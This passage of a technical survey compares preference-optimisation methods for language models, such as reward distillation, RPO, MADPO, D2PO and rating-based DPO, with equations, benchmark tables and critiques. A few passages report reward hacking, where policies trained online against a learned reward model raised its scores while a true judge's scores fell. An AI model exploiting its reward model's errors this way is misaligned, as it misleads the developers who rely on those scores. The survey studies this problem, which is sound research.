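Here the scores determine the whole margin, whereas with an offset the labels still determine part of it. The pair needs no label, because swapping the two answers changes the sign of both m and Δ and leaves the loss unchanged.

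### A target the margin can reach

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so in the training data one answer in each pair is always preferred to the other. The DPO loss on such a pair, −log σ(m), keeps falling towards zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it. The squared loss reaches zero at m = Δ and rises beyond that point. The table compares the two losses for Δ = 2. A training step widens the margin where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive.

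| Margin m | DPO loss | DPO slope | Squared loss | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.50 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 9 | +6 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 | 64 | +16 |

The margin is β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so at β = 0.1 a score difference of 2 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 20. The policy's odds of the first answer against the second must then be e^20, or about 485 million, times the reference model's. If the answers are 200 tokens long, shifting the log-probability of each token in one answer by only 0.1 produces this gap. At β = 1, the same score difference corresponds to a gap of 2 and a factor of about 7.4.

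Matching reward differences also helps when two answers are nearly tied. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that the two answers have equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. DPO pushes these answers apart as hard as those in any other pair, while the squared loss keeps the margin between them at zero.

Likelihood displacement can still occur with a finite target. Like the DPO loss, the squared loss depends only on the margin, so it can reach zero while both answers become less probable.

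### Reward model distillation

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed this loss in the most detail. They first showed that if no answer occurs in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough, every global minimum of the standard DPO loss gives the rejected answers zero probability. The preferred answers only need a probability above zero, however small, so the policy can put almost all of its probability on text that occurs nowhere in the data. Changing β only affects how fast training approaches such a solution.

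They also analysed a toy model that picks each word independently. In this model, DPO training steadily lowered an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability and moved probability to sequences that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one.

The main positive result is that the squared loss has the same solution as RLHF. Suppose the error in matching reward differences is zero for every pair of answers to a prompt. Then β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y) has the same value for all answers, so π_θ(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this is the optimal policy π_r from the DPO derivation. The proof doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy.

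The result requires training on every possible pair, across all prompts and all answers, but a real dataset has only a handful of answers per prompt. The loss fixes the policy's relative probabilities for the two answers in each training pair. How the policy divides its probability between these answers and all others depends on how the network generalises. Reinforcement learning narrows this gap in coverage by sampling answers from the current policy and scoring them, including unusual ones missing from the dataset.

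Distillation takes little extra compute. Developers score the training answers once, in parallel, before training starts, and scoring a finished answer takes far less time than generating one token by token. After that, the training loop is nearly identical to DPO's.

### Allowing for a wrong reward model

Matching a poor reward model exactly would only transfer its errors. Fisch and colleagues therefore proposed a pessimistic version with a set S of plausible reward models. The policy should maximise

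min over r in S of [average r over the policy's answers − average r over the reference model's answers] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Training rewards the policy only for improvements that hold under even the least favourable reward model in the set. A larger set offers more protection but also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because almost any change will lower the score from at least one reward model.

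According to their second theorem, among the policies that are optimal for some reward model in S, the solution is the one with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This forward KL divergence is an average over the reference model's answers, and it grows quickly when the policy assigns very little probability to an answer the reference model often gives. The equivalence holds if S also includes all weighted averages of its members. An example shows why this condition is needed. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 50% each, and S contains only two reward models, one that scores A higher by 1 and one that scores B higher by 1. Any move away from 50% makes the worst case worse, so the best policy is the reference model, which is optimal for the average of the two reward models but for neither alone.

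In practice they minimise

min over r in S of (m − Δ_r)² + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

where Δ_r is the score difference under r and γ sets the strength of the penalty. On each mini-batch the policy moves towards whichever reward model it already matches best. With a single reward model, the penalty still has a pessimistic effect, as it amounts to hedging over all rewards that roughly agree with that model.

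Fisch and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a deliberately skewed dataset. They trained an oracle reward model on human preferences, relabelled all the pairs with it, and then selected 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won a chosen share of the time, from 20% to 80%. The oracle tends to favour longer summaries, so the hard cases are those where the shorter summary wins most of the training pairs. No policy was trained on the oracle's scores. Each distilled policy learned from a reward model trained on the same skewed pairs that DPO used, and all the models started from PaLM-2-XS, so neither extra labels nor a bigger model can explain the differences.

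When the data favoured short summaries, all the distilled policies had higher oracle scores than DPO and IPO, and a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won in more than 60% of pairs, plain distillation from one reward model scored highest. Adding the forward KL penalty to ordinary DPO, with no reward model, did not improve on the distillation methods, so most of the benefit seems to come from the regression.

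The ensemble had an advantage over DPO because it was built with the knowledge that length was the problem. Its five members were trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80% of the time. When the data favoured short summaries, the policy often ended up closest to the members with the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training, which uses no such knowledge, gave no improvement.

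On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with no artificial bias, the differences between the methods nearly disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, win rates against the starting model were 64.2% for DPO, 65.6% for plain distillation and 65.8% for the ensemble. When DPO and plain distillation were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time.

### DRDO and its separate reward head

Nath and colleagues combined a regression with a preference term in Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO). They first train an "Oracle" reward model on the preference pairs, with an added language-modelling loss to help it generalise. The policy then minimises

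(Δ − (r̂_1 − r̂_2))² − α · (1 − p_w)^γ · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / (1 − π_θ(y_l|x)) ),

where Δ is the Oracle's score difference, p_w = σ(log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)) measures how strongly the policy already favours the preferred answer, and α and γ are constants. There is no reference model.

In the first term, r̂_1 and r̂_2 come from a reward head, a linear layer on top of the policy's hidden states that isn't used when the policy generates an answer. They are not implicit rewards, so although the term looks like distillation, it sets no target for the policy's own margin. The regression affects the answers only indirectly, by changing the layers that the reward head and the word predictions share.

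The second term must therefore produce most of the change in the probabilities. When applied to whole answers, it mainly trains the policy to imitate the preferred one. At a log-probability of −38, π_θ(y_l|x) is about 3 × 10^−17, so the denominator is effectively 1 and the logarithm reduces to log π_θ(y_w|x). The rejected answer matters only through the weight (1 − p_w)^γ. That weight depends on the policy's confidence, not the judges', so the term still pushes the policy towards the labelled winner even when the label was effectively random.

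In the main test, the researchers trained Phi-3-Mini on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o compare summaries of 1,000 news articles. DRDO beat DPO in 80.8% of comparisons and beat the ensemble version of distillation in 78.3%. These large margins shrank when GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with ones written by people. DRDO won 47.2% of those comparisons, the ensemble method 45.6% and DPO 41.5%.

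DRDO is meant to help most with ambiguous preferences, but the results don't show this. Nath and colleagues trained separate models on about 10,000 easy pairs, where annotators were confident and the summaries very different, and about 10,000 hard ones. DRDO's win rate against DPO was 79.1% after training on the easy pairs and 79.8% after training on the hard ones. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo preferred DRDO to DPO in 61.6% of cases. On UltraFeedback, win rates were 72 to 76% for the larger models, but the judge was the Oracle, which had also supplied the training targets.

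In an ablation with only 40 prompts, the full method beat the preference term alone 85 to 15 and the regression alone 90 to 10. One would expect the regression alone to be weak, since its loss never acts on the probabilities directly. Developers can compute the Oracle's scores in advance, and dropping the reference model saves memory compared with both DPO and reinforcement learning. But the reward head learns only from the dataset's answers, and the method never evaluates what the policy itself writes.

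### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

NVIDIA introduced Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). In NVIDIA's DPO training, the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers both fell, even when the preferred answers were good. DPO also made the model "unlearn" rejected answers that were only slightly worse than the preferred ones.

RPO matches m to η · Δ, where η scales the rewards, but the Nemotron-4 team measured the mismatch with a KL divergence instead of a squared error. Apart from a constant, the loss is

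−σ(ηΔ) · log σ(m) − (1 − σ(ηΔ)) · log σ(−m).

This is the DPO loss with a soft label. With η = 1 and a score lead of 1.1, σ(ηΔ) is about 0.75, so the pair counts as if three out of four judges had chosen the first answer. As with the squared error, the loss is lowest at m = ηΔ. As the score lead goes to infinity, the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

The two versions differ in how they treat large score gaps. The slope of the KL version is σ(m) − σ(ηΔ), which always lies between −1 and 1. For a target of 6 and a margin of 3, this slope is only −0.045, because both values correspond to a near-certain win, while the slope of the squared loss is −6. Much of the training with squared error therefore goes into matching the exact size of large gaps, which hardly affects which answer is better.

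Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared these choices in a controlled setting. They used scores from one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the ground truth for labelling answers, training with RPO and grading the finished policies. Fine-tuned Llama 3 models wrote the answers to 120,000 user prompts, and each pair combined the best of several sampled answers with a random one. "Online" runs sampled new answers from the policy during training. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's answer scored higher than its starting model's.

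| Loss | Answers per prompt | Source of scores in training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2, fixed | True judge (order only) | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, KL version | 2, fixed | True judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared error | 2, fixed | True judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| RPO, KL version | 4, fixed | True judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, KL version | 4, online | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
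| RPO, squared error | 4, online | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO, KL version | 4, online | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The first two rows count somewhat against the idea behind this family of methods. RPO used exact scores from the judge that later graded it, while DPO used only their order, yet RPO did no better. Squared error did clearly worse. The choice of pairs may partly explain this, since the best of several answers is seldom nearly tied with a random one.

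The table also shows that sampling new answers during training, instead of using a fixed set, raised the win rate by about 8 percentage points for both model sizes with the KL version and four answers per prompt. The loss formula is the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues showed that the squared version, applied to newly sampled answers, is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. Repeating the whole procedure also helped. The advantage of online training shrank with each round because offline training then also received new answers from the improved policy.

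Online training lost its advantage when the true judge was unavailable. With a reward model learned from the preference pairs, the online policies barely improved on their starting point and did much worse than offline DPO on the same pairs. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell, a case of reward hacking. Training on a fixed set of answers gives a policy fewer chances to find errors in the reward model, which may be why Fisch and colleagues could distil from reward models trained on the same pairs as the policy without doing worse than DPO.

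### RPO in the Nemotron models

The reward model for Nemotron-4 340B was trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples and then used to score most of the synthetic preference data. After one round of DPO, the developers ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the reference. The first RPO round raised the strict IFEval score for following instructions from 61.7 to 78.2 and the GSM8K mathematics score from 88.5 to 91.1. After the third, the scores were 79.9 and 92.3.

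The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* credits RPO with these gains. But the DPO round used 160,000 pairs with stricter filtering, and no run continued with DPO on the larger set used for RPO, so the results don't separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new data. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), developers picked the best of several candidates for each of two 8-billion-parameter models. The chosen candidate was trained with three rounds of offline RPO for one architecture and two rounds of DPO for the other.

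Online RPO produced the most striking result. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), two rounds raised a 49-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard, a test of chat quality, from 69.1 to 88.1. The rewards came from a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model, so the gain partly reflects outside information. With β = 0.00001 and η = 3, a score lead of 1 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 300,000, which no policy gets near in 500 training steps. The target's being finite therefore had no practical effect, and the scores determined the direction and size of each update, much as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

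The same team trained its largest model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also used GRPO, with a generative reward model. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model that teaches chat skills to the others learned them mainly through RLHF, with a generative reward model comparing each of its answers to a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B. NVIDIA thus moved to online training, for which it had the reward models and computing power.

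### When the data come with ratings

Some datasets already contain a rating for each answer, in which case no reward model is necessary. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, proposed two main ways to use the difference Δ between two ratings:

- Rating DPO (RDPO) has the loss −log σ(m − (β/β₁) · Δ), where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. This is an offset with a minus sign.
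- ML-RDPO has the loss −log σ(m) + (Δ − m)²/(2V), the DPO loss plus the distillation loss. It follows from maximum likelihood if each rating gap equals the true reward gap plus Gaussian noise with variance V.

A third variant, RIPO, is distillation with a constant added to the target. When the label on a pair never varies, RDPO has no finite target because m can still grow without limit. ML-RDPO has a finite target in this case because of its squared term.

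Ratings help in theory because labels carry little information about large reward gaps. The better answer wins 99.3% of the time with a gap of 5 and 99.97% of the time with a gap of 8, so telling the two gaps apart takes thousands of labels. For this reason, known error bounds for label-only methods grow exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward, whereas the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially with R_max and V.

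For RDPO, the guarantee covers both good and bad ratings. The shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

√( C · min{Err_DPO, Err_ratings} ),

where Err_ratings is the average squared difference between the rating gaps and the true reward gaps, and Err_DPO is the corresponding error term for DPO, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Accurate ratings thus improve on the DPO bound, and poor ones do no harm. However, this holds for β₁ = β · Err_ratings/Err_DPO, and a developer rarely knows either error. The protection against bad ratings is also less surprising than it looks, since a very large β₁ switches the ratings off.

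The factor C reflects the disadvantage of using a fixed set of answers. It averages the ratio of a policy's probability for an answer to that answer's frequency in the data, weighting each answer by the policy's probability. If a policy gives 30% probability to an answer that makes up 0.3% of the data, that answer alone adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 to C. Reinforcement learning would sample such an answer often and score it each time, while data collected beforehand may contain few ratings of it.

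The experiments used UltraFeedback with its GPT-4 ratings and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, ML-RDPO in two and NVIDIA's RPO in one, so no method that used only labels or only ratings came first.

The experimental settings complicate the comparison. RDPO used β = β₁ = 0.1, so with perfect ratings its best implicit reward is twice the true reward. DPO would learn the same reward at β = 0.05, so some of RDPO's lead over DPO at β = 0.1 may come from weaker regularisation. ML-RDPO used V = 0.01. For a rating gap of 2, the slope of its squared term is then 400 times that of the DPO term at the start of training, which makes the loss almost identical to plain distillation. Viano and colleagues trained their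 distillation baseline at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which could account for part of the gap between it and ML-RDPO.

The tests with damaged ratings are more informative. Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the two answers in 10% or 30% of the pairs. Performance dropped quickly at β₁ = 1/40, where training relies heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings had a similar effect to swapping them. ML-RDPO can also handle missing ratings because its two terms are separate, and it still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings. Random damage is a mild test, however. A rater that consistently favours long answers would violate the Gaussian assumption, and more data would not average out the error.

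### Several candidates at once

Pairs are not essential to any of this. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, fit the policy to a distribution over K candidate answers to the same prompt. The policy's average log-probability per token gives each candidate a score s_i, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities p_i that add up to 1 over the candidates. A reward model's scores r_i then define the target

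q_i ∝ p_i · exp(η · r_i/τ),

where η is a step size and τ the temperature of the softmax. Training minimises the cross-entropy between q and p. Suppose p is 50, 30 and 20% for three candidates with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With η/τ = 1, the target is 18, 29 and 53%.

The formula has the same form as the optimal policy in the DPO derivation because q also maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty, here (τ/η) · KL(q ‖ p). The normalising sum has only K terms, so a computer can add them up, whereas Z(x) in the DPO derivation runs over every possible answer.

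The other difference from the DPO derivation is that p comes from the current policy instead of a frozen reference model, so the target moves as the policy trains. Once the policy has reached 18, 29 and 53%, the next target is about 4, 16 and 80%. Only the length of training limits this shift. If training continues, the best-scored candidate ends up with nearly all the probability, however small its lead in score.

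Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-410M, a small model, with UltraFeedback pairs, so K was 2 and the experiment did not test the method on more than two answers at a time. Over three random seeds, the policy scored the preferred answer higher in an average of 56.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO and the 50% expected from guessing. The average lead of the preferred answer rose from 0.14 to 0.54, but this is hard to interpret because the target changes. No judge evaluated answers the models generated. Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary. They say PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison, since DPO had no reward model, and warn that badly calibrated scores could distort the whole target distribution.

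Unlike PPO, DDO-RM does not generate and score new answers at every step, and it uses an exact target instead of a noisy gradient estimate. But the cross-entropy depends only on how the candidates compare with one another. If all K candidates are poor, the method still trains the policy to prefer the least bad one and cannot find a better one.

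## Weighting pairs, choosing pairs and adding a second loss

Offsets and regression targets act directly on the implicit margin. A learned score can also be used to weight pairs, choose pairs or add a second loss term, without changing −log σ(m).

### A different β for every batch

Much of the work on weighting started from the finding that no single β suits all preference data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's HH dataset of assistant dialogues. In the original, the two answers in a pair are often close in quality. The other version widened the gap by replacing the rejected answers with ones from a small fine-tuned model. On the close pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 42% to 33%, but a higher β helped on the pairs with wide gaps.

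β-DPO therefore adjusts β for each batch of training pairs:

β_batch = [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)] · β₀.

M̄ is the average implicit margin in the batch, M₀ is a running average over earlier batches, β₀ is the usual value of β (typically 0.1), and α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a batch whose average margin is one unit above M₀ gets a β of 0.15, and one that is one unit below gets 0.05. The method also samples the pairs within a batch, favouring those with margins near M₀, because pairs with very large margins add little to training and pairs with very negative margins may be mislabelled. By default the margins come from the policy itself, so no second model is needed.

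Wu and colleagues considered a separate β for each pair but found it unstable. They report improvements of more than 10% over DPO on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

### MADPO: a weight for every pair

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objected that a batch mixing easy and hard pairs still gets a single compromise β, that the sampling step discards useful pairs, and that β can turn negative. A negative β would train the policy to prefer rejected answers. By the formula, β is negative only when a batch's average margin is more than 1/α below the running average, or 2 units for α = 0.5.

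MADPO keeps β fixed and weights each pair's loss instead. Developers first train a reward model on the preference pairs, freeze it, and compute Δ, its score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. The loss is then −w(Δ) · log σ(m), with

w(Δ) = σ(c · Δ)/σ(Δ) if Δ > −τ, and w(Δ) = 1 otherwise.

The threshold τ separates hard pairs from easy ones. The coefficient c depends on the size of the gap, |Δ|:

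c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + K · e^(λ(|Δ| − τ))), where K = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min).

The weight is close to c_max for near-ties, equals 1 at the threshold and approaches c_min for very clear wins. The constant λ sets how abruptly the weight changes. The table uses c_max = 4 and τ = 7, which Rho used in one of the tests. It also uses λ = 1 and c_min = 0, the setting that dampens easy pairs most.

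| Reward model's lead for the labelled winner, Δ | Coefficient c | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| +3 | 3.79 | 1.05 |
| +1 | 3.97 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 3.97 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 3.79 | 0.0002 |
| −10 | not used | 1 |

If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1 in a hard pair, and its scores are correct, judges choose A 73% of the time. Judgements for A get a weight of 1.34 and judgements for B a weight of 0.07. The best implicit margin is Δ plus the log of the ratio of the two weights, here 1 + log(1.34/0.07) = 3.97, or c · Δ. The policy learns a preference about four times as strong as the judges'.

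For an easy pair with a lead of 10, the weights are 0.66 and 1, so the best margin is 10 + log 0.66 = 9.58. Rho's first proposition gives the best margin as c · Δ for every pair, which would be 0.65 here, but its proof covers only pairs below the threshold. A second proposition correctly shows that the best margin rises with c, but not by how much. The weight of a clear win never falls below 0.5, so the damping can lower the best margin by at most log 2, or 0.69.

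With one label per pair, the best margin is infinite whatever the weight, as in DPO. The weights still matter because pairs compete for influence over the same parameters. The biggest changes in the table are to pairs with Δ between −τ and 0, where the label contradicts a modest lead in the reward model's scores. These pairs have almost no influence on training. Amplifying hard pairs therefore largely filters out suspect labels, though labels that contradict a lead of 7 or more keep their full weight.

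Two further guarantees concern stability. The first is that the weight never exceeds 2, so the slope and curvature of the loss are at most twice their largest possible values in DPO. The second is a theorem that bounds how much the loss can change when the reward model's parameters are wrong. This bound gives little practical assurance, because part of it doesn't shrink as the number of pairs grows. Another part does shrink, but its constant includes e^(4α₀), where α₀ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. A score gap of 7 requires α₀ to be at least 3.5, which makes the constant more than a million.

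In a stress test, Rho inverted the labels of easy pairs amounting to 30% of the data. Without the rule that sets w to 1 below −τ, a pair with Δ = −10 would get a weight of about 7,500. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the rule and stayed close to DPO's with it. This shows numerical stability but not resistance to bad labels, because the inverted pairs still get a weight of 1.

### How MADPO performed

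Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 human-labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained the reward model on the same pairs, so MADPO had no extra labels. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 other posts, with each pair shown in both orders, and a win counted only if the same summary won both times. Across five sampling temperatures, MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 65 to 68% against IPO, 31 to 35% against DPO and 2 to 11% against β-DPO. The standard error is up to 3 percentage points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO could be due to chance.

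An ablation supports the arithmetic above. Against the starting model, DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45%. Damping easy pairs alone raised this to 48 to 52%, while amplifying hard pairs alone raised it to 80 to 83%. Full MADPO beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points when the model always chose the most probable token, and roughly tied with it otherwise.

MADPO's results also depend heavily on β. With β fixed at 0.1, its net win rate against the starting model was 39% for c_max = 2 and 59% for c_max = 6, well below the results with a tuned β. Rho tuned β for DPO over the same three values, so the comparison is fair, but the weights may help partly by making a low β safe to use. All the results come from one model family and one task, and Rho doesn't claim they generalise. Omni-DPO (2025), which Rho cites as related work, also takes into account how well the policy has already learned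 each pair.

### What fresh samples add

Weighting pairs differently cannot control how much probability the policy gives to answers missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the data compare only A with B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has the same loss as one that gives them 15%, 5% and 80%, because A is three times as likely as B in both. The losses are equal whatever the weights, even if C is a terrible answer.

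Sampling from the policy would add C to the data. If a reward model trained on the old pairs then compares C with A, the new pair includes an answer that the policy writes, but its label is only extrapolated from old judgements. If a person or a stronger model compares them instead, the label also adds new information.

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, combined the two kinds of label. Their discriminator is a separate model that judges answers, by default a Bradley-Terry reward model. Training alternates between two steps:

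1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, the discriminator picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on this "silver" pair.
2. At intervals, a trusted judge labels a small number of recent pairs, usually those that the discriminator scores most nearly equal. Both the discriminator and the policy then train on these "gold" pairs.

The discriminator never trains on its own labels. Singhal and colleagues reasoned that a model with few gold labels can learn to judge answers sooner than to write good ones.

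They first measured the effect of fresh samples alone, using 50,000 gold pairs collected in advance. The four tasks had known reward functions: the number of different nouns in a short text, the number of words used from a list of 30, how much more probable a text is under a large model than under a small one, and closeness to a correct worked solution in arithmetic. Higher is better in every column.

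| Method | Nouns | Listed words | Large vs small model | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on fresh pairs labelled by a frozen reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

The reward model learned from the same 50,000 labels that DPO used directly, so the gain in the last row required no new judgements. But on most tasks, this frozen labeller became less accurate on the policy's new answers during training, at times falling to about 50%, no better than guessing. This fits the poor results that Sun and colleagues had when they trained online with a learned reward model.

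D2PO's discriminator kept its accuracy because it received gold labels for recent answers. In the main comparison, every method had the same number of gold labels, between 2,600 and 5,600 depending on the task, and D2PO added 16,000 to 64,000 silver ones. On three of the four tasks, D2PO either reached a higher reward than training on fresh gold pairs alone or reached the same reward with fewer gold labels. On the word-list task, 100 gold labels collected during training were as effective as 300, although the reported reward of about 35 is above the task's stated maximum of 30. The advantage was unclear in arithmetic.

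A more realistic test used Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 supplying 500 gold labels during training at about $60 per run. D2PO achieved the highest reward from the judge it trained on, but length-controlled AlpacaEval scores showed no consistent pattern.

Keeping the discriminator separate also seems to matter. When the policy labelled its own answers, training failed on nouns and arithmetic and went badly on the word list, probably because the policy's labelling errors fed back into its training. But the self-labelling version did best on the remaining task. A separate DPO-trained model worked about as well as a reward model.

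D2PO's main lesson is that a labelling model needs new judgements as the policy changes, or the policy may learn to exploit the labelling model's errors. This still applies to the reinforcement learning that large developers have since turned to.

### Putting the score in the prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used a judge's scores, but without new answers or a new loss. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, first released in 2024, they turned each preference pair into two. If the preferred answer has a score of 9 and the rejected one a score of 8, they add an instruction to the first copy to write an answer of score 9 and keep the original label. In the second copy, they change the requested score to 8 and reverse the label. After ordinary DPO on the doubled dataset, users ask the model for a score of 10.

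The reward for an answer y under a requested score g is −(g − r(x, y))², so the answer whose score is closest to the request is preferred. The two copies of a pair push the policy in opposite directions, so any part of the update that ignores the requested score tends to cancel. The rest teaches the policy which features go with which score. A good answer that narrowly lost is still the right answer to one of the requests, so the policy is less likely to unlearn it. On the test set, DPO sharply lowered the probability of rejected answers with scores of at least 5, while training on the augmented data lowered it only slightly.

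Zhang and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's scores. The table shows Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its score on Arena Hard.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 24.3 |
| DPO | 21.5% | 21.9 |
| DPO, asked for a score of 10 | 24.4% | not reported |
| Augmented data | 31.2% | 30.1 |
| Augmented data, half of the prompts | 29.6% | 26.9 |
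| Augmented data, scores from DPO's implicit reward | 32.6% | 28.3 |

Using half of the prompts, which gives a dataset of the original size, produced nearly the same gain, so neither the doubled number of pairs nor the instruction alone explains it. The last row is the most informative, because its scores came from a model trained by DPO on the binary labels. GPT-4's ratings had no direct part in those scores, yet the result was about as good. The method therefore seems to extract more from the existing labels, though it requires an extra training run.

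Extrapolation to a score of 10 worked only moderately as a control. Asking for scores of 8 and 6 gave 28.7% and 25.6% on AlpacaEval, both above ordinary DPO. On six academic benchmarks, the average gain over DPO was below one point for every model and slightly negative for Mistral 7B. The method is also still limited by its fixed dataset, since its pairs contain the same answers as before. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with fresh answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five separate scores from a public reward model, they reached 56.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 53.7% for SimPO.

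### Arranging the batches

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, changed which pairs appear together in a batch. Their method, Reward Margin Optimization, uses the raw margin δ, the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. It has three parts:

- A filter removes pairs that the starting model ranks against the label if DPO training on the full dataset makes their margin even lower. It also removes some of the pairs with margins close to zero.
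- A sorting procedure spreads small and large margins across every batch, then swaps pairs between batches whenever a swap raises the total variance within batches.
- A second loss term, λ · σ((δ̃ − δ)/α), rewards larger margins, where δ̃ is the median margin of the model used for filtering.

All the margins come from the policy's starting point or from a copy trained on the same pairs, so RMO needs no outside data. The text describes removing near-ties, but the printed formula keeps pairs with small margins and drops those with large ones. The experiments removed only about 6% of the pairs, which fits the text because few margins are that small.

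The extra loss term is weak at first. With λ = 2, α = 125 and a DPO β of 0.1, its slope at the median margin is 0.004, compared with 0.05 for DPO at the start of training. The two slopes become similar when the implicit margin reaches about 3, so the term mainly keeps widening gaps that DPO would barely change. This conflicts with the aim of regression methods, which give the margin a finite target.

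Ru and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 8,000 HH pairs and had GPT-4o compare each with its starting model. RMO's raw win rates were 4.9 points above DPO's on average. Adding only the varied batches to DPO raised the win rate by 2.5 points, adding only the filter raised it by 2.1, and adding only the extra loss term raised it by 1.1. Each win rate has an uncertainty of about 1.8 points, so the evidence that the extra term helps is weak.

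The explanation based on batch variance is also doubtful. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, deliberately uniform batches (margin variance 623) gave a length-controlled win rate of 49.7%, random batches (19,164) gave 50.0% and optimised batches (20,509) gave 53.8%. If variance were the cause, a thirtyfold increase would be unlikely to add only 0.3 points when a further 7% increase added 3.8.

### A second loss for other goals

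Preference pairs don't capture some goals. For example, a developer may want text at a certain reading level, but nobody labelled the data for it. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) addresses such goals with a separate loss term computed on single answers.

They objected that an offset like MODPO's can shrink a pair's gradient but never reverse it, however strongly the score favours the rejected answer. This objection holds when each pair has only one label, but MODPO's target can be right when labels for the same pair vary.

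Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) minimises

L_pref − γ · exp((α/β) · A(x, y)) · log π_θ(y|x),

averaged over the data. L_pref is an ordinary preference loss, such as DPO's, and γ sets the strength of the new term. The advantage A(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x) is the auxiliary reward minus a baseline for the prompt. A small network on top of the policy estimates the baseline, with a stop-gradient so that its training doesn't alter the policy. The new term is a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning: the policy imitates every answer in the data, but imitates those with a high auxiliary reward more strongly.

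The intended combined optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) + α · R(x, y))/β),

where r is the reward behind the preferences. The baseline drops out because it depends only on the prompt. This is the same kind of target as MODPO's, a weighted sum of two rewards. However, the proof uses the reverse KL divergence, an average over the policy's own answers, while the training term comes from the forward KL, an average over the target's answers. The optimum therefore doesn't carry over exactly to the loss that UPO minimises.

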